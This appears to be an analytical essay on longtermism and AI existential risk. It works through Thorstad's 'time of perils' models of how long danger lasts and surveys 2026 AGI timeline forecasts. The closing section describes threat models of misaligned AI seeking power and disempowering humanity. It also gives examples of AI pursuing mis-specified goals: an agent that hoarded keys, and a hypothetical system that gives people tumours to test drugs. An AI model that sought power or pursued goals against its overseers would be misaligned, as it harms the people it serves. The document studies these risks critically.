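Alexander thought that longtermists and people who count only the living would rarely disagree in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people is worth 7,000 lives, which he estimated good charities could save for about $30 million. Someone who counts only the living should prefer the charities if spending $30 million on prevention would provide no more than that chance. But Alexander expected it to reduce the risk by much more, so even they should prefer prevention. He allowed some exceptions. A longtermist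 might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, because the gain would compound over centuries, or to improve society's values gradually.

MacAskill agreed that even people who cared only about the next 20 years should do far more about global catastrophes. But he thought the agreement between the two outlooks was fragile, so he wanted people to argue for their goals rather than for the means that currently serve them. For example, people who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow. Similarly, people who join a campaign on AI only because they are afraid of dying may leave it once the danger seems remote or the benefits seem worth the risk. That line of thought can lead to Bostrom's case for launching AI early.

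He also doubted that fear of AI was the easier message. In tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the educated public preferred the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to "existential risk", and ranked AI last among about ten dangers that governments should prepare for. Those tests date from before most people had used a chatbot, so they are poor evidence about opinion now. One reader replied that people must accept that AI risk is real before they will work on it, so starting with longtermism means having to persuade them of a second claim as well.

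The two outlooks disagree in the following hypothetical case. Suppose a government can afford only one of two AI programmes. The first would remove a 1% chance that a rogue system soon kills five billion people and the survivors rebuild within a few centuries. The second would remove a 1% chance that, 80 years from now, AI systems begin to enforce one generation's values and nobody can ever change them. Life under those systems would be comfortable, but the future would be only half as good as it could have been.

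If only people alive now count, the first programme saves 50 million expected lives and the second saves almost none, because nearly all people alive today will have died by then. A longtermist who uses Bostrom's count would value the second at 5 × 10¹³ lives, a million times that 50 million.

Alexander could reply that governments seldom face such a choice, and that research on controlling AI may reduce both dangers. MacAskill thinks locked-in values account for a large part of what humanity stands to lose, so he sees the second programme as close to central. How often the two outlooks conflict therefore depends on how likely AI is to spoil the future without first killing many people.

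MacAskill has the stronger argument here, because a campaign built on the fear of death gives its supporters no reason to choose the second programme. But his approach would not win over voters who have already rejected the longtermist argument. Under Shulman and Thornley's rule, the first programme would be worth up to about $6.5 trillion to Americans, while spending on the second could not much exceed what they were willing to give, perhaps the $1.65 billion a year.

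## How the length of the dangerous period changes the value of prevention

Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives depends on humanity lasting about a billion years. If humanity avoids a catastrophe this century but faces the same danger in every later one, it will probably die out long before then, and most of those lives will never happen. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) concludes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that anyone who thinks existential risk is very high should value preventing it less than people usually do, unless they also expect the danger to end soon.

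### A danger that never ends

Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The risk of an existential catastrophe is *r* in every century, and every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Humanity then has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. Adding up the centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives the expected value of the future:

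*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth 4*v* at a risk of 20% per century, which Thorstad uses to represent pessimism, and 999*v* at a risk of 0.1%.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The programme is therefore worth

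*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The programme is worth 0.01*v* whatever the level of risk, because the risk cancels out. If the risk is 20%, a relative cut of 1% adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival and protects a future worth five centuries. If the risk is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.02 points but protects a future worth fifty centuries.

Even 0.01*v* is a lot. With 100 million births a year, a century contains about ten billion lives, so 0.01*v* is equivalent to 100 million of them. But on Bostrom's count, adding 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival would save 20 trillion lives, 200,000 times as many. Thorstad denies that prevention has astronomical value, but he does not deny that it is worth paying for. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, he grants that some measures may justify their cost by protecting people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's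 cost-benefit case does not depend on how long the danger lasts.

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so we can also compare equal cuts in percentage points. This comparison is even less favourable to the pessimist. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5*v*, because the same percentage point protects a longer future in the second case.

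Prevention is worth more if later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting the risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*, so a 1% cut is worth 0.05*v* at a risk of 20% per century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth about 0.45*v*. If it grows with the cube, which might describe people settling the galaxy in every direction, the cut is worth about 6*v*. Growth raises the value of prevention far more when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2% per century, a 1% cut is worth almost 5,000*v* if value grows with the square of time.

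Even a programme that lowered the risk in every future century would achieve surprisingly little if the risk started at 20% per century. Thorstad calculates that a permanent 10% cut would be worth 0.56*v* and a permanent 90% cut 45*v*. He doubts that an institution founded today could keep reducing risk for millions of years.

### A danger that ends

The time of perils is a hypothetical limited period of high existential risk, followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. The name comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets whose inhabitants discover science and suddenly gain the power to destroy themselves. Some limit how they use that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity could survive its most dangerous period by acting wisely over the next few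 centuries, and that our descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

To model this, Thorstad lets the risk stay at *r* for *N* centuries and then fall to a much lower level, *s*, for ever. A future that is already safe is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, by the same sum as before. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

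The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed *fv*. The second is the gain from reaching safety. The programme adds *fr* to the chance of surviving this century, but humanity must also survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries before it can enjoy *S*.

Suppose the cut is 1%, the risk during the dangerous period is 20%, and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century. The safe future is then worth 9,999*v*.

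- If the danger lasts one century, the first term is 0.01*v* × 0.2 = 0.002*v* and the second is 0.01 × 0.2 × 9,999*v* = 19.998*v*. The total is 20*v*.
- If it lasts twenty centuries, the first term is 0.01*v* × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or 0.010*v*. The second is 0.002 × 0.8¹⁹ × 9,999*v*, or 0.288*v*, because there is only a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen centuries. The total is about 0.3*v*.
- If it never ends, the programme is worth 0.01*v*, as in the simple model.

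The table applies the formula to other cases, still with a 1% cut and a risk of 20% while the danger lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20*v* | 0.16*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.1% | 2.0*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.83*v* | 0.28*v* | 0.04*v* |
| 0.01% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.2*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.30*v* |

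Prevention therefore has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. If the risk fell from 20% to 1% per century, humanity would still last only about 10,000 years on average. Ord estimates the risk from all natural dangers together at 0.01% per century, so reducing total risk to that level means removing nearly all human-made risk and keeping it away for about a million years.

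The formula also shows that whether pessimism strengthens the case for prevention depends on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts one century, a higher risk makes a 1% cut more valuable. If it lasts twenty, the cut is worth about 1.9*v* at a risk of 5% but only 0.3*v* at 20%. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should make a great effort to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

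### Wisdom, space and wealth

Sagan thought we were in danger because our power had grown faster than our wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how such changes could lower the risk 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%. A country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it began to care about everyone. Thorstad says that many countries are this large, but only India and China are, so the increase would be greater for most countries. But having twenty or even a hundred times as much reason to act does not reduce the risk by the same factor. Governments are also limited in how patient they can be, because voters may reject one that is much more patient than they are.

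Sagan also thought that every civilisation that survives must settle other planets. A second planet would help humanity survive an asteroid or a supervolcano, but natural dangers account for only 0.01 percentage points of the roughly 17% risk that Ord estimates for the century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that already controlled the Earth, and suspects that someone could carry a deadly pathogen there. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are probably many millennia away. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have only about an 11% chance of lasting one millennium.

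A more developed argument starts from wealth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed, in an abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019), that existential risk first rises and then falls as the world gets richer. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, which they call a Kuznets curve. Poor countries accept smoke in exchange for factories, and rich ones pay for filters. In his model, as Thorstad presents it, the risk at any time is proportional to

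*C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*

where *C* is the output of ordinary goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and *ε* and *β* are positive constants that measure how strongly each affects the risk. Both kinds of output depend on the number of workers and on their technology.

Suppose that *ε* and *β* are both 1, and that 99 of every 100 workers make ordinary goods while one works on safety. Technology then makes everyone ten times as productive, and nine of the 99 move to safety work. Consumption still rises about ninefold, but the ratio of *C* to *H* falls from 99 to 9, so the risk falls to one eleventh of what it was. Richer people have good reason to make this change, because another car or holiday adds little to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Aschenbrenner shows that, under some conditions, the best division of labour lowers the risk so quickly that humanity has a real chance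 of lasting billions of years. The main condition is that extra consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than extra safety work lowers it.

Faster growth might therefore be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that it reduces the time spent at each level of technology and brings forward the date when people can afford more safety. At a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk would be 33% if the world spent 200 years at a dangerous stage, but 18% if it spent 100. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Stopping growth is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. But faster growth lowers the total only for state risks, and does little to reduce the danger of making each new invention.

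Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections:

- People worry about AI and engineered pathogens because of advances in technology, not because consumers buy more goods. In the model, the same advances in technology do not drive the risk directly.
- Safety technology can itself be dangerous. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.
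- Aschenbrenner describes the best possible division of resources. Real governments underspend on safety because each country pays the full cost of its efforts and shares the benefits with everyone else.

A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, raised the more serious difficulty that fear of conquest can lead countries to pay for dangerous weapons however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when they were richer than they had ever been. Greater wealth may well help, but something else must also restrain rivals, and a few people expect AI to provide that restraint.

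### What AI would do to the length of the danger

Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, made the most confident case for later safety in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022), arguing that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Some of his reasons don't depend on superintelligence. Rich societies could protect themselves against natural disasters, detect and sterilise pathogens cheaply, feed themselves through a nuclear winter, make most goods locally, and settle space. But he also expected aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police systems to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thought a state this robust was more than 50% likely.

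Shulman was replying to *the discount rate is not zero*, a forum post that estimated humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years, which implies a risk of about 1.2% per century. The post argued that old threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technology keeps getting cheaper. AI might also be aligned at first and become misaligned later, so people would have to guard against it indefinitely.

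One participant asked why aligned AI should defeat hostile AI almost every time, and suggested that failures might create a 1% to 5% risk per century. Shulman answered that a rogue system is most dangerous early on, when most of the solar system's energy and materials are still unused and it could multiply quickly. Once trillions of aligned systems were using those resources, they would vastly outnumber any newcomer and could detect or stop it. He put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, apart from exotic possibilities such as our world being a simulation that gets switched off.

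This disagreement changes the value of prevention by a factor of at least 10,000. If the dangerous period lasts one century and carries a 20% risk, cutting that risk by 1% is worth about 2,000*v* with Shulman's later risk of one in a million, but only between 0.2*v* and 0.04*v* with a later risk of 1% to 5%. Neither estimate of later risk is based on measurements, since nobody has yet built a society with aligned superintelligence.

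If AI is the main source of danger and building it safely removes that danger, the risky period could last less than a century, so preventing an AI catastrophe would be extremely valuable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, also points out that superintelligence may be impossible, in which case it would pose no risk. But an AI that was merely harmless would do nothing about nuclear weapons or pathogens, which could still keep the later risk too high for humanity to have an enormous future.

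If aligned AI also suppressed the other dangers, every existential risk that came before it would matter more. In the formula, *r* includes all dangers, so removing 0.2 points of existential risk from pandemics would be worth as much as removing 0.2 points of AI risk. Delaying a disaster until the protection was in place could be enough, but a shorter delay might achieve almost nothing. A commenter on *the discount rate is not zero* calculated that postponing the extinction of ten billion people by one second adds only 317 years of human life.

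A system powerful enough to kill everyone would probably also be powerful enough, if it served human aims, to find a hidden laboratory or disable a missile. Great danger now followed by great safety later is therefore less surprising than it first looks. But the defence would have to stop every attack for thousands of centuries. Safety from extinction could also come with lock-in. If AI police enforced a dictator's rules for ever and life under them was worth a tenth as much, the gain of 20*v* in the example would fall to about 2*v*.

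AI could also open a new dangerous period, for example by helping people invent weapons faster than they can learn to control them. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)*, transformative AI speeds up growth without reducing existential risk, and the yearly risk of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of risk, so no safe period ever arrives. In another version, the risk levels off. If risk keeps rising, prevention this century would protect even less than in the simple model. For example, if the risk were 20% this century and 40% in every later one, a 1% cut in this century's risk would be worth only 0.005*v*.

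Thorstad leaves AI out of his case against the time of perils because he thinks a single paper can't settle the questions it raises. His arguments therefore weaken the hope that wisdom, wealth or space will end the dangerous period, but they do not refute the hope, held by many people who worry about AI, that AI itself will end it. Someone who shares his separate doubts about AI risk might also doubt that AI could make us safe.

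### The forum analysis of the AI version

Rethink Priorities examined that version in a forum report on what it called the "time of perils-based case" for reducing existential risk. The case depends on four broad claims: existential risk is high now and people can reduce it; aligned AI will then lower the risk and keep it very low; the future will be long, large and good; and that future has overwhelming moral weight.

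The report divides these claims into 18 premises. The first five follow an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. These are that companies will be able to build AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position, that they will have strong reasons to use them, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some unsafe systems will seek power, and that at least one will permanently disempower humanity. Another premise is that other risks are serious but not so great that they destroy us before aligned AI arrives.

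The later steps could fail even if people built aligned AI. The AI might make the world richer but not much safer, or humanity might survive this dangerous period and die out in a later one. Continued suffering among farmed and wild animals might also make the future bad overall.

Rethink Priorities gave no probability for any premise, but thought a low credence in the whole case was reasonable. Anyone who relied on this case alone would have to let chances of less than 1% guide their decisions. For example, if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each was 80% likely, the chance that all were true would be 1.8%. This figure could be much too low, because some premises tend to be true together and others may be unnecessary. Rethink Priorities calls the premises placeholders and does not present them as a strict logical argument.

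### Whether a small chance is enough

Even a low credence that the danger will end soon may make prevention much more valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts one century, after which risk falls to 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that it never ends. A 1% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × 20*v* + 0.99 × 0.01*v*, or about 0.21*v*. That is 21 times its value in the simple model, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the danger ends.

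In reply to Thorstad, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that showing the stakes are low requires showing that the time of perils is vanishingly unlikely, and that it isn't enough to call the arguments for it inconclusive. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog applies the same reasoning to much larger numbers. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives in expectation. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but only as a subjective judgement.

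Uncertainty about the risk makes prevention more valuable only if the world might be dangerous now and safe later. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The expected future is then worth about 5,000*v*, while a constant risk halfway between the two would give only 9*v*. Shulman used a similar point, from the economist Martin Weitzman, to argue that the distant future still counts for a lot when the risk is uncertain. But a 1% cut in the risk is worth 0.01*v* in both worlds, and therefore overall, because the world with more risk to remove has correspondingly less future to protect.

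Thorstad replied to Yetter-Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He argues that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols" in which everyone who ever lives is tied up and made to listen to Christmas songs, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks the time of perils needs evidence before it deserves a probability of 1%, particularly in its strong form. That form requires risk to be 10% to 20% this century, fall within a few centuries to perhaps a hundred-thousandth of that, and then stay low without exception for a million years or more.

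He also argues that longtermists can't use this reply too often. Suppose that preventing extinction initially seems ten billion times as valuable as the best way of helping people today. If the chance of lasting safety is put at one in 100,000, that falls to 100,000 times. If doubts about how many people will live, whether their lives will be good and whether to gamble on small chances each divide it by another 100, the advantage is gone. Thorstad calls this "shedding zeroes".

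Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, and had used 1% as an illustration for readers who found it plausible. He did not consider the carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. He also said that the paper he was criticising had never argued that the probability was negligible. The 2022 version does call the hypothesis "probably false", but someone who gave it a 40% probability could say the same. Another commenter suggested that the real dispute was whether the probability is below about one in 10,000.

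Yetter-Chappell is right that an inconclusive case can still matter, but how much credence it deserves needs an argument, as Thorstad says. The time of perils has some historical support, which the carols lack. Natural risk was very low for at least 200,000 years, so if today's risk is high, it is the exception. But the danger rose because people invented powerful technologies, which they will keep, so something would have to bring the risk back down. Shulman gives a fairly specific account of how aligned AI could do this, though nobody can test it yet.

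Small probabilities also raise the problem of fanaticism, letting tiny chances of vast gains decide what to do. Greaves and MacAskill, as Thorstad quotes them, suggested that a well-spent billion dollars would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and thought this too large to dismiss. If there is only a 1% chance that lasting safety would follow, the chance of securing an enormous future falls to one in ten million. The mathematician Émile Borel would dismiss that chance, since he recommended ignoring chances of around one in a million, but the philosopher Bradley Monton would still count it because his limit is far lower, at 5 in 10¹⁶.

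The probability needed to change the value of prevention also depends on how long the safety would last. In the example with a later risk of 0.01%, a chance of about one in 2,000 that the danger lasts one century doubles that value. If the safe period would last a billion years on average, one in two million is enough. But a billion years of safety is less plausible than a million, so the longer future strengthens the case for prevention only if its probability falls by less than a factor of 1,000.

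## How soon advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

A statement such as "AI could kill everyone by 2040" combines three claims: AI with a given ability will exist by then, such AI would cause a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would follow soon enough to happen by then. People who reject the statement may reject only one of these claims. For example, one forecaster might expect AGI in 2030 but think it fairly safe, while another might expect it in 2090 but think it would be deadly.

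### From arrival to catastrophe

Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI, based on a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. That averages about 0.1% a year. If AGI instead had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the total risk would still be 10%, but it would fall within about 14 years. The average would then be about 0.75% a year, roughly seven times the earlier rate.

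The risk for the whole century would rise too, because AGI could still arrive after 2040. If the chance of arrival reached 90% by 2120, the risk for the century would be 18%. An earlier arrival might also make AGI more dangerous, since researchers would have less time to learn how to align it and governments would have less time to write rules for it. If that raised the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives from 20% to 30%, the risk by 2040 would be 15%.

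A hostile AGI that arrived in the 2030s might kill nobody until the 2050s if it needed 20 years to build the robots and factories that would let it do without people. But the last chance to stop it might come much earlier, perhaps within months of its arrival.

### Forecasts of arrival

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked its panel when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

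The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The "if" makes a difference. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The even-odds date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, also reports a 10% chance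 by 2027.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and 1,580 of those who replied were eligible. The project found invitees through papers at six leading academic venues. The companies that build the most advanced systems now publish less at these venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (early 2026) reported that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the site's forecasters had expected AGI to be about 50 years away.

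The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved slightly earlier again.

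| Forecast | When people made it | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
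| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | General AI | 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2028 |

Some recent predictions are earlier still. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich did not define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether he was right. By Benaich's own scoring, two of his ten predictions for the previous year came true, five were partly right and three were wrong. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

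### How far the definitions explain the differences

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts found that researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, but to be able to fully automate every occupation only by 2098. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. AI Impacts thought differences in definition and wording were partly responsible for the 56-year gap, but could not fully explain it. Quoting only one date gives a misleading picture of what these researchers believe.

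The forecasts of 2028 and 2050 also conflict less than they seem to, because they define the milestone differently. The 2028 forecast is for an automated coder, which has to replace one kind of worker at one company. The 2050 forecast is for the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI, which has to outperform strong professionals in law, medicine, accounting and all other desk work, and be sold to the public. Software companies could stop needing programmers in 2028 while hospitals waited another twenty years for an AI that could match their best diagnosticians. Metaculus's long-running question on general AI uses another test, which requires the system to assemble a model car as well as answer difficult questions.

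The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will equal or surpass the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, a higher standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, thinks AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years to reach this level after the automated coder arrives, allowing for AI speeding up hardware design and production. Five years after Kokotajlo's date would be 2033, some 17 years before the expert panel's median. So the two groups must still disagree about how quickly success at coding would spread to other work.

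Part of that 17-year difference may come from different assumptions about policy. Lifland and colleagues now forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. That is a strong assumption, given that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The expert panel made no such assumption, so its members could allow for new laws, voluntary pauses or a war over Taiwan.

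Much of the uncertainty would remain even if experts resolved their disagreements. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. An expert whose best guess is 2050 may therefore think 2035 and 2070 are both quite possible.

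Perhaps none of these milestones is the right one for estimating danger. A system might help a terrorist design a pathogen without being able to do an accountant's job. Another might do all desk work superbly but be unable to run a copper mine, which it would need to do to survive without people.

### What the measured trends show

The testing organisation METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds with a given probability. This length is called the model's time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

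When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so most of the growth the median expert had expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

The experts' longer forecast was more cautious. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies a doubling about every year and a half to two years from the April level. Their forecast for the end of 2026 implied a doubling roughly every seven months, so they evidently expected progress to slow sharply, which has not happened so far.

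Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lifland and colleagues put the best score at 161 in August 2026 and estimate that it is rising by about 15 points a year. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, and the faster trend continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

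Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI's progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that interpreting their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

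This record gives some reason to prefer earlier dates than the expert panel's. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because forecasters were much more accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little change in employment or economic output by now.

These measures are also limited as predictors. METR's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models well, so its graph is least reliable for the models that matter most to forecasters. Lifland and colleagues write that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the horizon's growth should speed up as training improves, and this disagreement alone can produce very different forecast dates. Similarly, no score on the Epoch index corresponds to the ability to evade human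 control.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, progress could become far faster than any past trend. In a pilot survey on this possibility, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical measurements. METR says that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Eighteen people are too few to show how common each view is.

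Lifland and colleagues now rely mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

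log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the estimates of today's uplift and the doubling time. If today's uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, the date moves to spring 2029, and if it is 1.04, the date moves to spring 2030. If today's uplift is 2 but the doubling time is lengthened to ten months, the date is early 2030.

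The evidence for these inputs is thin. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate of the uplift from AI rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because engineers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement that lies between these estimates.

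Lifland and colleagues also compared actual AI progress with the scenario in *AI 2027* and estimated that it has moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo finds it reassuring that several methods give similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out.

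Even if AI makes coding much faster, research might speed up much less. Suppose programming is half of the work in AI research and AI makes it 20 times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/20, or 52.5%, of the original time, so research goes less than twice as fast. For a larger speedup, AI must also help with the other half, which includes deciding which experiments to run. There are some signs that it can. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at such decisions on tasks with checkable answers. But many important research decisions have no answer that anyone can check quickly.

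For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each improvement must lead to another at least as large. If a better model makes research 10% faster, and each gain leads to another half its size, the gains add up to only 20%. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the last, they keep growing until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips or the months it takes to train a new model. Coding uplift shows that the first step has begun, but we can't tell from it whether the later gains are shrinking or growing. The time to catastrophe depends heavily on which is true.

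### Whether capable AI would seek control

A very capable system causes harm only if it acts harmfully or somebody misuses it. Much of the concern about loss of control rests on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system that wanted to cure cancer or manage a warehouse would do better with more money and computers, and worse if somebody switched it off. Carlsmith argues that at least some misaligned systems would therefore seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity.

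Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this leaves a large gap. A system may not pursue power even if power would help it, because it may have other goals that conflict with pursuing power. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. A system that does pursue power might also want only a little, but Carlsmith's argument works only if many systems want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

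People usually try to fill this gap by pointing to mistakes in training. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test more drugs.

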